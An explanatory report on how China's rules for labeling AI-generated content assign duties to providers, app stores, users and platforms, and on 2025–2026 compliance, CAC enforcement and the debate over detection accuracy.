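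## Who must label, check and declare, and how this has worked

The Measures impose duties on everyone who handles AI-generated content before the public sees it: the service provider, the app store, the user and the distribution platform. Suppose a user makes a realistic video of a car crash with an AI app, downloads it and posts it on Douyin.

### One video from the generator to the platform

The app store makes the first check, before a user installs the app, by reviewing the developer's labeling materials under Article 7 of the Measures. Article 12, in the AGORA text, also requires the service provider to submit such materials to regulators when it files its algorithm or undergoes a safety assessment.

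When the man generates the clip, the service provider must put a visible notice on it, because viewers could take the crash for a real one (Article 4). The provider must also write an implicit label into the metadata (Article 5). The file he downloads must contain both. The provider must explain in its service agreement how it labels content, and prompt users to read the agreement (Article 8).

He can also ask the provider for a copy without the visible notice. He needs no particular reason, and the provider can refuse. If it agrees under Article 9, its service agreement must make him responsible for the labeling, and the provider must keep the logs for at least six months. When he posts the clip, the platform should read the metadata and add its own notice, which in effect ends the exception. If the platform fails to do this and the clip causes trouble, the logs could show that he asked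 for a copy without the notice.

When he posts the clip, Article 10 requires him to declare that it is AI-generated and to use Douyin's labeling function. The article also bans malicious tampering and forgery, which protects real footage too, because a false AI label could discredit a video of an actual crash.

Douyin's own duties are in Article 6. It must provide the labeling function, remind users to declare AI content, and check the metadata of what they upload. The notice it adds depends on what it finds:

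| Category | What the platform finds | What the notice tells viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | An implicit label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| User-declared | No implicit label, but the user declares AI content | The content may be AI-generated |
| Suspected | No implicit label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects the content is AI-generated |

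If the implicit label is intact, Douyin must confirm that the clip is AI-generated, whether or not the man declares it. If the label is missing and he says he used AI, viewers learn only that the clip "might" be AI-generated, presumably because the platform can't verify what he says.

Article 6 doesn't specify how hard a platform has to look for traces of AI. OCPL reads it as a duty to detect AI content actively, much as Webster did. Yu Yonghe of the CAC disagrees. In the article that Geopolitechs translated, he writes that the system doesn't require platforms to detect generated content, because the drafters considered what platforms could manage. On either reading, platforms must check the metadata. But if the crash clip has no implicit label and the man doesn't declare it, a platform that misses it could cite Yu in its defense.

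### How the companies complied

The large platforms announced their labeling policies around the time the Measures took effect. WeChat told users to label their AI content and not to tamper with labels it had added, according to Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Weibo added a button for reporting other people's unlabeled AI posts and that Xiaohongshu (RedNote) reserved the right to label AI content that users had not declared. Douyin said it would put a cautionary tag on undeclared material that its tools suspected was AI-generated, according to Caixin. Caixin also describes changes at AI developers, such as a disclaimer now included in text copied from Zhipu AI's chatbot.

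Service providers have handled the Article 9 exception in different ways, and OCPL found several approaches within ByteDance alone. Its short-video service Dramart explains the legal requirements to users who choose output without a visible watermark. Dreamina, its image and video generator, puts a visible watermark on output for free users but not for paying users. The Measures don't forbid charging to remove the watermark, which gives providers a commercial reason to make it a nuisance. Seedance 2.0, a ByteDance service for users abroad, leaves the watermark off by default. It doesn't have to follow the Chinese rules, although people in China can reach it through a VPN.

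According to Yu, in the first four months major AI services, including Doubao and DeepSeek, labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content and supplied over 1 billion files containing labels. Platforms including Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu and Weibo added notices to more than 220 million items. Yu calls these statistics preliminary and doesn't explain how the companies counted. Most of the 150 billion pieces were presumably chatbot replies that stayed in the chat.

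The platforms' figure is more relevant to what the public sees, but there is no total to compare it with. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips were produced in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. Nobody knows how many of those clips people posted, so we can't calculate a labeling rate from the two numbers. They do show that the system was working on a large scale within months.

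Yu also cites a survey of internet users that the secretariat of the standards committee TC260 ran one month after the Measures took effect. Of the respondents, 76.4% had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them identify AI content. Yu gives no sample size. The survey is reasonable evidence that people saw the labels, but respondents could not know how many unlabeled AI videos had reached them.

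### Action against missing labels

The CAC acted first against mobile apps, in a decision that Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* dates to 25 November 2025. Regulators summoned the operators of "a batch of" apps, set deadlines for corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025).

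The CAC later acted against user accounts, on 12 February 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. It announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items (TechNode, 2026). The violations included fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and invented incidents. Such a drive is likely to target someone who posts a fake car crash, but probably not someone who forgets to label a harmless cartoon.

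In the best-known case, the CAC announced on 28 April 2026 that recent inspections had found labeling failures at three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese CapCut), the character and story app Maoxiang (Catbox) and the generator Jimeng (Dreamina). The state newspaper China Daily reported the statement the same day in Jiang (2026), *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. The CAC found violations of the Cybersecurity Law and of the rules on generative AI and labeling. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible.

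Neither China Daily nor Xinhua mentions a fine on the company, and Reuters noted that the statement gave no details of the penalties. It is also unclear which labels were missing. Dreamina's sale of copies without visible labels may have been unrelated to the penalties, since Article 9 allows such output.

The clearest account of a violation involves a much smaller company, a Sichuan firm that offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, an app that runs inside WeChat. The CAC published the case as part of a batch on 15 September 2026. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) reports that the firm used no explicit or implicit labels and put no visible label on exported files. The regulator ordered the mini-program offline. HexCode concludes that poor labeling may lead directly to removal, but the company had also skipped a compulsory security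 assessment, so the case doesn't show what penalty missing labels alone would bring.

The OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a 2 May entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a larger but less reliable figure. Its summary, which the OECD marks as AI-generated, gives no period for the removals, so the total may include the accounts from February.

### The wider campaigns

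Most of the large numbers from 2026 come from campaigns where labeling was a minor concern. On 30 April the CAC announced a four-month Qinglang campaign against AI misuse. Its targets included disinformation, harm to minors, distortion of literary classics and low-grade "digital swill", according to CGTN's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) reports the results of phase one, and Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports those of phase two.

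A separate drive on short videos began in May. "AI-generated" is one of six standard tags for such videos, but the cases the Cyberspace Administration of China publicized in July were staged dramas passed off as real life, such as a "single father" delivering food with a child. In November the regulator turned to accounts that used AI to imitate celebrities, many of them to sell goods, according to Xinhua's notice *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026), which doesn't mention labels.

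| CAC action in 2026 | Main target | Items removed | Accounts penalized | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | AI content without labels | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | TechNode |
| AI campaign, phase one | AI products and unlawful content | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | HKCNA |
| Short videos, May to July | Missing or wrong tags of all kinds | Over 241,000 | Over 21,000 | Cyberspace Administration of China |
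| AI campaign, phase two, to 2 September | False, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Xinhua |
| November | AI impersonation of public figures | Over 47,000 | 3,961 | Xinhua |

Only the February row measures action on AI labels. The totals count what regulators and platforms caught, so a rise could mean more violations or more inspectors. According to the July notice, platforms corrected or added tags on short videos more than 1.275 million times in about two months. Wrong and missing tags were evidently common, though the CAC doesn't say how many of them concerned AI.

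The AI campaign did touch on labeling. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the CAC said that chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen had stepped up compliance with the labeling rules and that phone makers' app stores were rechecking apps already on sale.

OCPL describes a rough division of enforcement in which the CAC supervises companies and the police, under the Ministry of Public Security, pursue people who spread false information. The 14 cases that the ministry released in August 2026 include real counterparts to the man with the crash clip, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). A man surnamed Xue in Henan province had posted an AI-made car crash on Douyin, and another man had claimed that a carmaker's genuine video was AI-generated. Most of those involved received administrative penalties,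 and one faced criminal charges. Xinhua describes harm to companies' reputations and doesn't mention missing labels, so a truthful label might have helped Xue mainly by making the crash less believable.

### Unlabeled videos and wrongly flagged work

OCPL's mid-2026 analysis, by Zilan Qian, is the main independent account of what users see. In early June, after the AI campaign had begun, Qian found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video channels. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk had found the same on Xiaohongshu in February. Both researchers browsed without sampling or counting, so their findings can show that unlabeled videos were easy to find, but not what share of AI videos were unlabeled. They would also have missed any video realistic enough to fool them, and labels matter most for those videos.

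The opposite error is labeling human work as AI. Qian reports that many users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain of AI flags on text they wrote themselves, often after following a popular template. Platforms have also put "may contain AI" notices on digital artists' pictures, and some artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove they made the work. These are users' own accounts, and some may be untrue, but few people would livestream themselves drawing unless the flags were causing them problems. The complaints can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people whose work the platform classifies correctly have no reason to complain.

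Studies that Qian cites help explain both errors. Commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images fell to 55% when AI had altered only part of a real image. Other detectors lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models. These studies did not test the Chinese platforms' systems, which may be better or worse. The platforms need detectors because labels can be lost or removed before a file reaches them.

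Xiaohongshu has a commercial reason to do more than the law requires, because automated accounts threaten the sense of human contact that draws people to the platform. OCPL reports that Xiaohongshu handled over a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026. More than 800,000 of these were AI-run accounts and nearly 150,000 were fake posts, so most of the cases were not about labeling.

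### The official case and its critics

Yu defends the system as a practical compromise. He writes that the drafters left digital watermarks optional because many small and medium-sized sites lack the skill to use them, and limited the implicit label to one platform to keep costs down. He argues that the system already limits false information and helps with copyright disputes, forged evidence and fraudulent refund claims, but he gives no figures for these benefits.

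Zhang Linghan made the case for labeling in *Leading international practices in labeling AI-generated content*, before the Measures took effect. Zhang, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, has contributed to official consultations on AI rules. She argues that labels help the public recognize synthetic content and help regulators trace it, and that the UN, the EU and several governments have endorsed labeling.

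One of her examples of the danger is a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong, in which criminals faked a video conference with a company's executives and stole up to HK$200 million. This example is weak support for labeling, because a private call never passes through the checks in Article 6 and fraudsters have good reason to avoid tools that label their output.

OCPL mainly criticizes China for having no measurable standard in force for how well platforms must detect AI content. The mandatory standard specifies the height of the lettering on a picture but does not limit the share of AI videos a platform may miss or the share of human work it may flag as AI. TC260 included a detection framework among six practice guidelines in August 2025, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). The detection guidance is not binding, and OCPL calls it vague. The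 EU's code of practice discusses error rates but sets no thresholds either.

Yu and Zhang come close to accepting this. Yu lists identifying generated content and the mutual recognition of implicit labels across platforms among the technical work still to do. He describes the next stage as a move from "basic implementation" to "comprehensive and standardized implementation". Zhang expects the system to shift from a formal check toward judging whether labels are reliable enough. They disagree with OCPL mostly about how much the system has achieved so far. Posting several hundred AI and human-made videos of known origin on each platform and counting the notices would be a fairly simple way to help settle that, but neither Yu nor OCPL reports such a test.

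A numerical target could also do harm. A platform that had to catch 95% of AI videos might meet the target by flagging anything doubtful, which would hurt the artists who already complain. OCPL accepts that full accuracy probably can't be achieved and suggests aiming for a tolerable level of AI disinformation, with periodic campaigns to keep it down. That is a sensible goal, but without error rates neither regulators nor the public can tell whether a platform has met it.

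### Webster's "coherent" system

Webster described the wider Chinese system to Tech Policy Press as "robust", "kind of coherent" and "already operating". "Coherent" describes the labeling rules well, at least on paper. The service provider writes a label that the platform can read. If the label is missing, the user's declaration serves as a backup, and if the user doesn't declare anything, detection does.

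The rules fit together less well in some cases, such as when a video made abroad arrives without the Chinese metadata. Labeling then depends on the user declaring that the video is AI-generated or the platform detecting it, and a CAC official says detection isn't mandatory. According to OCPL, it is also unclear how the CAC and the police refer cases to each other.

"Already operating" has also proved right, given the billions of labels and the penalties of 2026. "Robust" is much harder to defend, because unlabeled videos were still easy to find nine months after the Measures took effect and the CAC has relied on repeated campaigns. A company's familiarity with the rules, on which Webster relied, doesn't guarantee that it follows them. ByteDance owns Douyin, the platform he used as his example, yet three of its other products were in breach in April 2026.
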